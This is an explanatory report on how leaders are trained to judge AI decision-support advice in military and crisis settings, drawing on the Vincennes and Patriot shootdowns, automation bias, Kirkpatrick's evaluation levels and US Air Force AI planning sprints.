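# Training leaders to work with AI decision-support systems, and measuring whether it works

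## How leaders use AI advice and what training is meant to change

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to sort information, make predictions or give recommendations, but leaves the decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes software that exercises physical control, such as steering a missile in its last seconds, but includes software that proposes a target to an officer. It groups military uses into situational awareness (mapping forces, spotting odd ship movements), planning (resupply, response to mass casualties, possible courses of action) and prediction (when a machine will break down, whether a country is becoming unstable). Many products combine these uses. Some now run on large language models, so an officer can type a question in plain English and get a fluent answer.

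Armed forces already use AI decision-support systems in war, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment* that most military ones are still in research and development. They name systems in use in Ukraine, Israel and the United States, but they draw on press reports for how heavily US Central Command relied on one of them, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war against Iran. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that AI targeting leaves people less time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their warning doesn't establish how often human checks have failed.

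### From data to decision

In an invented case, a river is rising and a regional emergency manager must decide by evening whether to evacuate a district with a hospital in it. A model uses river gauges, satellite images and road reports to predict which buildings will flood, and recommends evacuation by midnight, with a probability attached. An analyst reads the output first, discards a reading from a gauge he knows is broken, and writes two lines for the evening briefing. A deputy cuts them to one. The manager decides after hearing only that the model predicts a flood.

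Something can go wrong at every step. The model may have been trained on data from a different place. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that recognises flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston but may do badly on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. Staff can also lose important information when they summarise. The same paper contrasts a flat statement that an uprising is 90% likely with a report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second wording gives a listener reason to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. In the flood example, the deputy's edit removed the probability altogether, so the manager can't weigh it against the danger of moving patients at night.

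Leaders differ from operators mainly in that they often get the system's output second or third hand, while an operator sits at the screen and can look again. Judging the advice then includes judging the people who passed it on, including whether they checked it and against what. There may be fewer of these people now. Kahn and colleagues cite the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Presumably that also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

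Leaders also decide in advance when a system may be used and how much error is tolerable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context of use, and that their forces prepare to change the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Probasco and colleagues compare this to rules of engagement, which commanders already tighten or loosen to suit the situation. In the flood example, the manager might set a threshold for evacuating buildings, and even the most careful analyst cannot make up for a bad choice afterwards. If she evacuates every building with a 30% chance of flooding, she will move many people unnecessarily, but a threshold of 80% will leave some people in houses that flood.

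Lavender, an Israeli system that helped generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, shows how much these settings can matter, though the facts are in dispute. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that the organisation dropped its case-by-case oversight after October 2023. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. On both accounts, the most important choice was a policy decision made above the level of the person using the system.

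### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Researchers call this tendency automation bias and divide its errors into commission and omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the manager evacuates a district that does not flood. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, nobody checks another district because the model did not mark it, and that district floods.

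Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. This tendency is called algorithm aversion, and people can show it even when they have evidence that the algorithm outperforms the alternatives.

Appropriate reliance means judging case by case whether advice is right, then following it if it is and overruling it if it is not. Moderate scepticism towards all advice does not achieve this. Suppose a system chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time. A manager who always follows it is also right 90% of the time, and over-relies on it in the other 10% of cases. If a course makes her warier and she overrules the system at random one time in ten, then in 100 decisions she will, on average, follow 81 of its 90 correct recommendations and overrule one of its ten wrong ones, making her right 82% of the time. She does better than the system only if most of the recommendations she overrules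 are wrong, which is why researchers score following wrong advice and overruling right advice separately.

A good system can make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Today's AI errors also tend to look plausible, so a leader can't rely on them to look strange.

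### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with some 290 people on board. Later writers give opposite accounts of what went wrong. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. According to an article from the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, AEGIS mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much. The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports neither account.

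AEGIS tracked aircraft and displayed what the sensors picked up. It did not identify types of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that it was never advertised as able to. Its data were accurate and showed an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off and transmitting a code that any civil or military aircraft can send.

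An operator applied the label "F-14". He had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civil traffic. The airliner flew on, but the area his equipment was interrogating stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters appeared briefly, and investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it. The operator attributed the code to the airliner and announced that it was a fighter.

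Then, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, another member of the team began reporting that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. His own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the console directly in front of him. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew as reliable. The captain, who was also fighting a gun battle with small boats, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The large screens he worked from could not show altitude in real time.

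The investigating officer thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the last false report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft kept closing and did not answer warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first told the public the airliner was diving. This may be one reason accounts still differ.

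The Vincennes is a case of under-reliance only in a loose sense, because nobody received a recommendation and rejected it. The crew had accurate data on their consoles, but they were under stress and already convinced that they faced a fighter, so they acted on that belief instead. Even that belief began with an operator reading too much into a signal on his equipment. The captain heard the staff's version and had very little time to ask what the consoles showed.

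### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Two shootdowns in the 2003 invasion of Iraq fit the definition of over-reliance better. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its crews shot both down, killing three airmen. American Patriot units engaged eleven targets in that campaign, so nearly one in five were friendly aircraft.

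The Army asked its research laboratory how this had happened. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but the finding never reached operator training. Patriot's culture instead valued "trusting the system without question", and crews practised routines. Hawley calls the result automation bias and warns against blaming the operators too much, who in one sense did what their trainers had taught them.

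Over-reliance was also only part of what went wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, agreed that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But it listed Patriot's operating philosophy as one of three shortfalls, alongside an electronic friend-or-foe system that performed very poorly and weak data links between air defence units. It added that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes military accidents, including the Vincennes and Patriot cases, to flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software. To the extent that this is right, a better training course for commanders would have prevented less than the phrase "automation bias" suggests.

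The Board's figures show why a leader needs to know more than a system's accuracy. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If, hypothetically, the software had caught every missile and mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones. About three in ten alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. The Board judged that a largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Choosing the mode to suit the conditions is more the commander's job than the console operator's.

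### What training should change, and how to judge it

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text from 2023 that calls for this kind of training. Under its provision G, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that they make judgments that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The word "approve" extends this to leaders as well as operators. The provision covers over-reliance but not under-reliance, so the designers of a course that left trainees distrusting all AI advice could still claim to have dealt with the one bias it mentions.

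*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, found many training resources for teams of people but "none explicitly devoted to human-AI teams", in which people and AI systems divide the work on a shared task. The committee wanted teams to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI so that they could cope when the system failed. It expected that instructors would have to keep revising courses because the AI keeps changing.

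Parts of that finding have dated. The committee treated AI's poor grasp of natural language as an obstacle to training, whereas Probasco and colleagues worry that language models make false statements that sound confident. Some dedicated training now exists. Probasco and colleagues point to a US geospatial intelligence programme that qualifies and certifies users of AI, and the US Military Academy at West Point describes human-machine teaming as a core skill for all its cadets. These accounts describe what is offered, not its effects. Even Kahn and colleagues, who found West Point cadets better calibrated than the public, can't show that training was the reason.

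Organisations commonly evaluate training on four levels, which the American scholar Donald Kirkpatrick set out in 1959. Reaction is what trainees think of the course. An emergency manager might call it useful on a feedback form. Learning is what she knows or can do when the course ends, for instance whether she catches a wrong flood forecast that the instructors planted in an exercise. Behaviour is what she does back at work, such as asking her analyst what the model's output is based on before she acts. Results are the benefits to the organisation, such as fewer needless evacuations and fewer people left in flooded houses. Each level is harder to measure than the one before, and the later ones depend on many things besides the course.

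Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next, especially when the test leaves out the difficult part of the job. According to Hawley, Patriot crews looked ready for combat because evaluators checked only that they performed routine drills satisfactorily. The Department of Defense inquiry likewise judged the Vincennes crew adequately trained for its mission. Crist, reviewing that inquiry in 1988, suggested that the Navy measure human performance in its battle simulations to see how overload and stress affected participants.

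## What leadership courses teach about working with AI

Courses on working with AI teach four things. The emergency manager in the flood example might learn facts about AI, such as that a model trained on past floods can do badly on a flood unlike them. She might learn to use a particular tool, including where to find the forecast and how to phrase a question. She might practise judging an output by deciding whether to trust tonight's forecast for this district. Or she might learn to decide when her staff may use a tool, for instance whether they may act on the flood model's forecast for a hospital, and how likely flooding must be before they do.

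The courses that armed forces have described in public seem to teach mostly facts and tools. The other two kinds are closer to a leader's job, but advice on teaching them is more common than courses that do.

### The Pentagon's 2020 strategy and what followed

In an AI education strategy required by Congress, the US Department of Defense (2020) called for "targeted upskilling across the entire DoD workforce" and sorted people into six groups by what they would do with AI: lead it, drive it, create it, facilitate it, embed it or employ it as end users. It sorted them because an engineer who builds a targeting model needs mathematics that a general can do without, while the general needs to know what to ask before approving the model. But commanders don't fit neatly into one group. A commander leads people who use AI and is also an end user when she acts on its recommendation, so a course written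 for one group would leave out part of her work.

The department's training combined open online courses, small live sessions, virtual classrooms and a final project in the learner's own job. The department was slower to decide who needed the training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's AI workforce in 2022 and 2023. According to DefenseScoop, the GAO found that the department had not formally assigned anyone to finish defining that workforce, and had no timeline for doing so or for developing a qualification programme. Without a list of who belongs to a workforce, it is hard to check whether the right people have taken a course.

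In November 2023 the department issued a new strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI. GAO lists the 2018 AI strategy and the 2020 data strategy as superseded by it, but does not mention the education strategy. More recent policy emphasises speed. In January 2026 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, issued three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda. Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's summary for defence contractors, lists rapid experiments with commercial models and faster hiring of AI specialists among the priorities.

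The research organisation RAND has suggested a more gradual route for the Air Force. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that RAND proposed "stackable" certificates, which people would collect over time to build AI skills and which would also modernise existing military education. A school could presumably revise one certificate when the technology changes and leave the rest alone. How much a commander could learn from a certificate about its holder's judgment would depend on the test for it.

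### Facts about AI and how to use the tools

The course with the widest reach, and perhaps the shortest, is the US Marine Corps' 45-minute online introduction to AI. Every Marine, active or reserve and of any rank, must complete it by 31 December 2026, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). In interview-style segments, experts discuss policy and military uses. A spokesman for the Marines' training command said the course would cover responsible use and how AI can support decisions, but that it aims to build awareness, not technical expertise. The Corps said in May that intermediate and advanced courses were in development.

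The introduction is partly meant to familiarise Marines with the language models on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Defense Department staff access to commercial AI on a secure network. Further teaching on the platform mostly aims to get people to use it. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, the Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, says training drives adoption and recommends walking staff through uses that help with their daily work. Officials put the number of users at 1.5 million. An adviser from the software company Workday said at the same event that the department had mostly given its AI agents paperwork. This kind of teaching may well be enough for paperwork. But a count of users is close to useless as a measure of judgment, because it includes people who accept every answer and may miss someone who saw a wrong answer and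 went back to doing the job by hand.

Specialists get far more training. Lieutenant General Milford Beagle, who commanded the US Army's Combined Arms Center, which oversees much of the Army's education, writes in *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (2025) that some courses at the Army's cyber school now include over 1,300 hours of data science, and that courses in sustainment (supply and support) include over 900. This training prepares specialists to examine a model for a commander, but it doesn't teach commanders what to ask the specialists.

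Japan's Air Self-Defense Force has also called for AI literacy education for its personnel, and researchers at the Maritime Self-Defense Force's staff college want more people who can work with AI analysis. In July 2024 the Ministry of Defense published its first basic policy on AI. The ministry expects AI to help commanders make decisions, but insists on human involvement because AI makes errors and has biases. The policy barely covers the politicians who would decide whether to use force.

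For civilians, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI runs a boot camp on AI for congressional staff from both chambers, one of several hands-on efforts to teach policymakers about AI models and their flaws. Congressional staff help write the laws that govern when agencies may use a model, though they seldom have to accept or reject a model's recommendation in a crisis. Facts that would only be background for a commander may therefore bear directly on their work. They still have to turn their knowledge of how a model fails into a sensible limit on its use.

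### Judging an output

Scholars who study decisions to go to war recommend that officials learn what a model's accuracy, precision and recall mean. The flood example shows how this helps with judgment. Suppose the model covers 200 buildings and marks 50 as likely to flood. Sixty buildings flood, including 40 that the model marked. Its precision is the share of marked buildings that flooded, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its recall is the share of flooded buildings that it marked, 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its accuracy is the share of all 200 buildings that it got right, 170 out of 200, or 85%. A manager who hears only "85% accurate" won't learn that the model missed 20 flooded buildings. Even a model that never marked any building would be 70% accurate, because 140 of the 200 buildings didn't flood.

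The same scholars want training to cover the model's training data, since a model may overlook cases that were rare in it. They also want analysts to practise early on the system they will use, because people judge an output partly by how the model has performed for them before. This is a reason to teach both general AI literacy and the particular tool. For example, practice with a flood model can show a manager that it fails in a narrow valley, which she wouldn't learn from a general lecture on machine learning.

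Ringquist and Thompson (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that Army teaching material already lists automation bias as one of seven biases, in a Center for Army Lessons Learned guide to data literacy for commanders and staffs. An officer can memorise that list and still accept a wrong recommendation when it looks plausible and the staff are tired.

One reason is that following the machine can be safer for a commander's career. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Army psychologist Michael Hay argues that a commander who trusts her intuition and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can argue that she used the most advanced tool she had. He wants leaders to question AI output in front of their subordinates, to keep staff talking to each other when a system gives a quick answer, and to prepare units for AI that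 is wrong, slow or unavailable. His article advises the Army and does not describe West Point's curriculum. Any of the four kinds of teaching could serve the academy's pathway in human-machine teaming.

Beagle writes that the US Army Command and General Staff College, which prepares mid-career officers for command and staff posts, has added a field guide to creative thinking to its curriculum. He also writes that the Combined Arms Center has changed its policy to let students in the Army's schools use AI tools. John Ringquist and David Thompson, who both teach at the Command and General Staff School, argue that training with AI must also include training against over-reliance on it. However, they are proposing what the school should teach rather than describing its current courses, and the field guide prepares officers at most indirectly to check an AI system's recommendation.

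British officials have gone further in teaching people to object, although not with AI in mind. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war criticised the government's flawed intelligence and its tendency to groupthink. Afterwards, the Ministry of Defence published *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook that tells staff anyone may challenge a plan and explains how to do so reasonably. In 2022 the ministry set up an office of net assessment and challenge, which has since worked with the Foreign Office to develop a training pack on challenge.

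Some scholars would make it a duty to question AI recommendations. They think AI literacy is necessary but not enough, since trained people may become overconfident or stop paying attention. One version treats the system's output like the work of an analyst who is expected to defend his reasoning, but people who think of software as a colleague may trust it too much. Another version sets up a separate team to attack the recommendation. The team needs some distance from the people it criticises, but if it is too far removed, nobody will listen to it. Both versions need a senior leader who wants to hear bad news. In a 2024 report for British intelligence bodies, the Alan Turing Institute suggested the lighter measure of offering short, optional expert briefings just before important national security meetings that rely on AI-assisted intelligence. Because the briefings would be optional, the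 leaders who most need them may skip them.

A course should explain that the duty to challenge means asking questions, not overruling a good system at random. Leaders also need time to ask them, and the captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes. The British material may help with planning over days or weeks, but it would need much adaptation for decisions made in minutes.

### Deciding when staff may use a tool

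Courses give the least attention to the fourth kind of teaching. The Marine Corps course covers policy and responsible use, so Marines learn what the rules are. But leaders also have to set rules for others to follow, such as the confidence levels at issue in the argument over Lavender.

The clearest teaching material on this is a fictional story, "The AI of Beresford Bridge", in which commanders too eager to experiment with AI systems end up breaking the rules of warfare. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned the writers P. W. Singer and August Cole to produce it and other stories about future threats, on the theory that people remember lessons better in that form. A story like this can start a good discussion about restraint, but it doesn't make the reader choose a limit and face the consequences. In the flood example, an instructor could have the manager set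 her evacuation threshold before she sees any forecasts, then show her who stayed in a flooded house and who evacuated unnecessarily.

Senior civilians could practise this on courses they already attend. The scholars who favour a duty to challenge suggest adding modules on automation bias to existing programmes for senior defence and other federal officials. They also warn that AI changes quickly enough to require refresher courses, which busy organisations may not release people to attend.

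### Should officers learn with AI throughout?

Officers are using AI in their coursework regardless of the rules. Devine and Graham (2026), in *Change or Just Cheating?*, describe students who submit AI-written essays and theses, and some who admit spending more time fooling detection software than thinking. Devine, who teaches in the Army's schools, and Graham, who recently graduated from one, call the cheating pervasive but concede that it is difficult to prove, so their claim is based on classroom impressions rather than a count.

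James Lacey, who also teaches officers, thinks schools must embrace AI completely or become obsolete. He argues that AI can greatly improve performance when people integrate it properly, and that only those who master working with it are likely to survive in the emerging form of education. He has acknowledged that well over half of his students use AI despite attempts to limit it.

Matt Woessner replied that schools can take a middle way. He has noticed that students who readily question their classmates accept what an AI tells them, so he would have them study its weaknesses, including how programmers' choices influence its answers. He would also use oral exams and other assessments without AI to check what students know themselves. He thinks human teachers are needed to instil the scepticism that makes working with AI productive. Lacey sharply criticised this reply and still favoured using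 AI all the time, and Woessner restated his case.

Devine and Graham think Lacey pays too little attention to students who let AI judge for them, and that Woessner's AI-free tests give too little weight to skill with a technology officers will have to use. They want students to practice deliberately both with and without AI, partly because an enemy may jam communications and cut off the tools when a unit most needs them. They also reject Benjamin Jensen's idea of turning military schools into small, elite laboratories for AI, because it would leave most of the force unprepared.

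None of the writers in this exchange wants to keep AI out of the classroom, but they disagree about how much officers must be able to do alone. Ringquist and Thompson give the most developed argument for requiring officers to be able to work without AI. Following Aristotle, they argue that people learn to judge by judging. An officer who defers to a system every day is practising deference, so his judgment may weaken even while the system's good advice improves his decisions. They add that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence. Beagle disputes that AI will make soldiers lazy, and expects those who understand the tools and use them responsibly to become more intellectually alert. Neither article compares officers taught in different ways.

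Much depends on whether an officer who first learned to plan without AI is better at spotting a bad AI plan. An experiment that Hay describes suggests unaided skill may not be enough. NASA gave some flight crews electronic checklists with automated cues and gave others paper ones. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. The pilots presumably knew how to work through a checklist without help, but that skill did not protect them well from a bad cue. This supports Devine and Graham's view that people need practice both with and without AI. But the experiment studied behaviour in the cockpit, so it can't settle how to teach a staff officer over a year.

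### What students have to show at the end

Of the courses and exercises whose final requirements are public, few test whether people can tell good advice from bad. This table uses Kirkpatrick's levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results.

| Course or exercise | Mainly teaches | What learners do at the end | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps introduction to AI | Facts about AI | Complete it by the deadline; Military Times mentions no test | None |
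| Defense Department AI training | Facts and tools, by role | A project in their own job | Behaviour, if someone scores the decisions |
| Army data-literacy pilot | Facts about data | A test, compared with one taken beforehand | Learning |
| Prototype planning exercise with an AI agent | Use of a tool | Receive feedback against a rubric | Learning |

The data-literacy pilot is the only one of these with a published score. Beagle reports that a group of non-commissioned officers averaged 62% on an assessment before the training and 92% after it. The assessment was developed with the Army Research Institute. He doesn't give the size of the group or a comparison with soldiers who did not take the training, so some of the gain could come from having seen this kind of test before. He takes the result as proof that soldiers can quickly gain and apply data skills. A knowledge test supports the claim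 that they can gain the skills quickly, but showing that they apply them would require measuring their behaviour. The pilot also concerned data in general, not AI recommendations.

The planning exercise comes closer to a leader's work. Devine and Graham describe an AI agent that helps students develop courses of action, then gives them feedback on how well they used its potential. They consider it a promising example of an "AI-infused" assessment. Judging students this way could reward over-reliance, because a student who rightly rejects the agent's plan may appear to have used it poorly. The instructor could add a wrong recommendation and give students credit for catching it. Devine and Graham would pair such exercises with "AI-proof" ones, in which students analyse an unfolding event and brief a senior leader in person. These are hard to run for large classes, so they suggest holding the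 briefings in small groups.

Statements of aims and content are available for Stanford's boot camp, the British training pack, Japan's literacy education and West Point's pathway, but there are no scores to compare with the Army's. The institutions may have scores they haven't released. One reason results are scarce, according to Beagle, is that the effect of military education becomes clear only when leaders apply it years later. That is true of behaviour and results, but a school can still check on the last day whether its students can catch a bad recommendation.

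According to ExecutiveGov's *Pete Hegseth Orders Professional Military Education Reforms*, the US defence secretary has told senior and intermediate military colleges to rely less on seminar participation when assessing students and to give substantial weight to comprehensive exams or a final wargame on national security and joint warfare. The department also plans common AI competencies for graduates of the senior colleges. ExecutiveGov reports these as separate measures, so a student might pass the final wargame without having to decide whether an AI recommendation was right.

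## What military and crisis exercises practise and record

An exercise can test judgment more directly than a lecture or an exam. Its planners invent the situation, so they know which aircraft are hostile, which roads are open and where the fuel will run out. Afterwards they can check whether an AI recommendation was right and what the trainee did with it. An instructor running the flood example as an exercise might decide beforehand that the hospital will stay dry. If the model recommends evacuating it, the instructor knows the advice is wrong and can record whether the manager follows it.

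The US military has published results from several exercises with AI, but they are mostly about how fast the software worked and what participants thought of it. One reason is that many of these exercises were held to develop the software, so the officers who took part tested it without being tested themselves.

### The Air Force's sprints in 2025

In 2024 the US Air Force's 805th Combat Training Squadron, also known as Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, began a series of experiments with AI for battle managers, who follow an air battle on screens and direct aircraft and weapons. The series includes the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force breaks command and control into 52 choices and that each of the early sprints focused on one. Software teams build a tool for that choice while battle managers try it and point out its faults.

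Much of the public information about the sprints comes from Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team in charge of the first sprint, as saying it showed how machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality". The figures published from later sprints support the claim about decision time better than the claim about decision quality.

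The second sprint, in summer 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. Six companies, anonymous at the Air Force's request, and a team of military programmers watched crews do the job without help, then each built and revised a tool. The Air Force then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools on speed, quantity and quality. This is a reasonable way to test whether a tool helps, but the results in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) mostly describe the software's own output. The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times more options than crews alone. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

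Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the sprints, told reporters that the AI generated attack plans about 400 times faster than people did, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The ratio compares the time per plan, 0.8 seconds against 320, and leaves out the time a commander spends finding the one good plan she needs.

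Some of the machine plans would not have worked, and Claude said a person would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future. According to the official account, the software's accuracy was comparable to people's, and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would not be, and a crew with three minutes per problem couldn't read all 300. The outcome would then depend heavily on which plans the tool listed first and whether the crew noticed when a bad one was at the top.

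### What 48% against 97% can show

In the third sprint, also in 2025, crews had the harder task of building a whole course of action from a commander's intent, such as moving aircraft to other bases or planning a bomber's route, refuelling and protection from air defences. Seven software teams took part again, this time with American, Canadian and British operators. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

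On these problems, at least one tool produced plans in roughly a twentieth of the time the crews took, and the Air Force rated its plans viable twice as often as theirs. Crews working by hand under time pressure wrote many plans that would have failed, so a course that taught them to distrust the software in every case would probably make their decisions worse.

But this compares the best tool's 97% with a typical human score of 48%. Picking the best tool after scoring also overstates its ability a little, since some of its lead may be luck. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the sprints and gave the figures, did not give an average for all seven teams' tools, or say who rated the plans and whether the raters knew which ones a machine had written.

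The more serious gap is that he gave no score for crews working with a tool, although the Air Force wants them to work that way. A commander carries out only one plan, so she has to pick a good one. Suppose a crew writes three plans, each with a 48% chance of being viable, independently of the others. A commander who can always tell a good plan from a bad one will have a viable plan to pick about 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³), but one who picks at random will get a viable plan only 48% of the time. With plans from the best machine, a random pick is viable 97% of the time. Judgment therefore matters less on average with the machine's plans, but it still matters a great deal when the commander is shown one of the 3% that aren't viable.

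The Air Force has not reported how often anyone in the third sprint caught a bad plan. The sprint would have been a poor place to measure this, because a crew that reviewed 100 of the best machine's plans would see only about three bad ones, and the difference between catching one and catching two could easily be chance. Testers therefore use seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations that they place in an exercise on purpose. The sprint also did not compare trained crews with untrained ones, so its figures can't show whether training helps.

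Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. His claim is hard to reconcile with the official account's definition of hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", because even the best tool's plans failed 3% of the time. Perhaps Ohlund meant only obvious nonsense. A tired officer is more likely to miss a subtler error, such as a plan in which the refuelling aircraft arrives ten minutes late.

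The scenario was also easier for planners than a real battle would be. The simulator could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves.

The participants' opinions were favourable. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American operator, was sceptical at first but came to trust the system more, describing some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave a good starting point. A course would have to teach operators to find and repair the other 20%. A rise in trust is welcome if people had trusted the tool too little, but it can also be the start of over-reliance. It is impossible to tell which happened here without a record of what operators accepted and rejected.

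### The 2026 sprints and their workload data

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the decisions from the first three sprints in a two-week event called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One tool identified and categorised what was in the battlespace, another matched it with weapons or other capabilities, and a third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) explains that each simulation used tools from different software teams, and that a program built by the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between the tools.

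Linking tools in this way also means that one tool's errors can pass to the next. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. An officer who sees only the final plan may not be able to tell that the first tool mislabelled an aircraft. The captain of the Vincennes was in a similar position when he heard "F-14" without seeing how the operator had reached that conclusion.

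Airmen and members of the Space Force who took part in MASH as operators did more than use the tools. They also stress-tested the software's decision logic and reported its limitations to developers sitting directly behind them, according to Henley in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. This is good practice in judging an output. A list of the faults they found would be useful in a classroom, but the public account includes neither that list nor the number of faults they missed.

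Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the research laboratory, saw a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action in the second week, which she credited to the collaboration between operators and developers. By then the developers had changed the software and the crews had practised with it for a week, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from each. Someone evaluating a course would need to keep the software fixed while the trainees learned, or at least record when it changed. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way, but that early trends resembled those of previous sprints.

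Another two-week sprint followed in July. Teams were asked to build tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Crews did baseline runs, then runs with the companies' tools, while software showed operators and developers how each trial had gone. The article does not give the results. If the Air Force releases them, they could show whether crews do better with a tool than without one, which the third sprint's figures could not.

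The July sprint also produced what ExecutiveGov calls workload data. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force unit that studies how people perform, did part of the analysis and had collected similar data in the second sprint. Frost said the data and direct observation showed that Air Force and Space Force battle managers face the same basic mental demands, and that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's attention. If the demands are the same, one course might serve both services. Neither public account gives figures, so it's impossible to say how much the workload fell or for whom.

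Even with figures, a lower workload would be ambiguous. An emergency manager might have less work because she accepts the flood model's forecast for every building, or because the model handles the obvious cases and leaves her time for the hospital. Her answers on a workload questionnaire might be the same either way, so telling the two apart would require a record of what she did with the wrong forecasts.

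Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who commands the squadron, said that the rules of engagement changed while crews were working on the July scenario. Trainers could borrow this idea, because a mid-task change forces a crew to ask whether a recommendation that was acceptable ten minutes ago still is. Ohlund wants future sprints to pose problems with no perfect answer, where crews must weigh trade-offs. Such problems would be closer to a commander's job, but they would make plans harder to score as valid or invalid.

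### African Lion 2026

African Lion is the largest US-led military exercise in Africa. In 2026, American forces trained in Morocco with 30 partner nations, and more than a dozen defence companies brought products for soldiers to try. In an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield, staff used Maven to combine battlefield data and suggest priorities, including what to target. Military and industry sources told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that users question Maven in plain English through Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic.

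In one drill, a person approved a target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that the decision took three minutes, and that five years ago it "might have taken two or three hours". But the older figure is his estimate, and the public account includes no comparison drill without AI. Better communications or a well-rehearsed staff could explain part of the difference.

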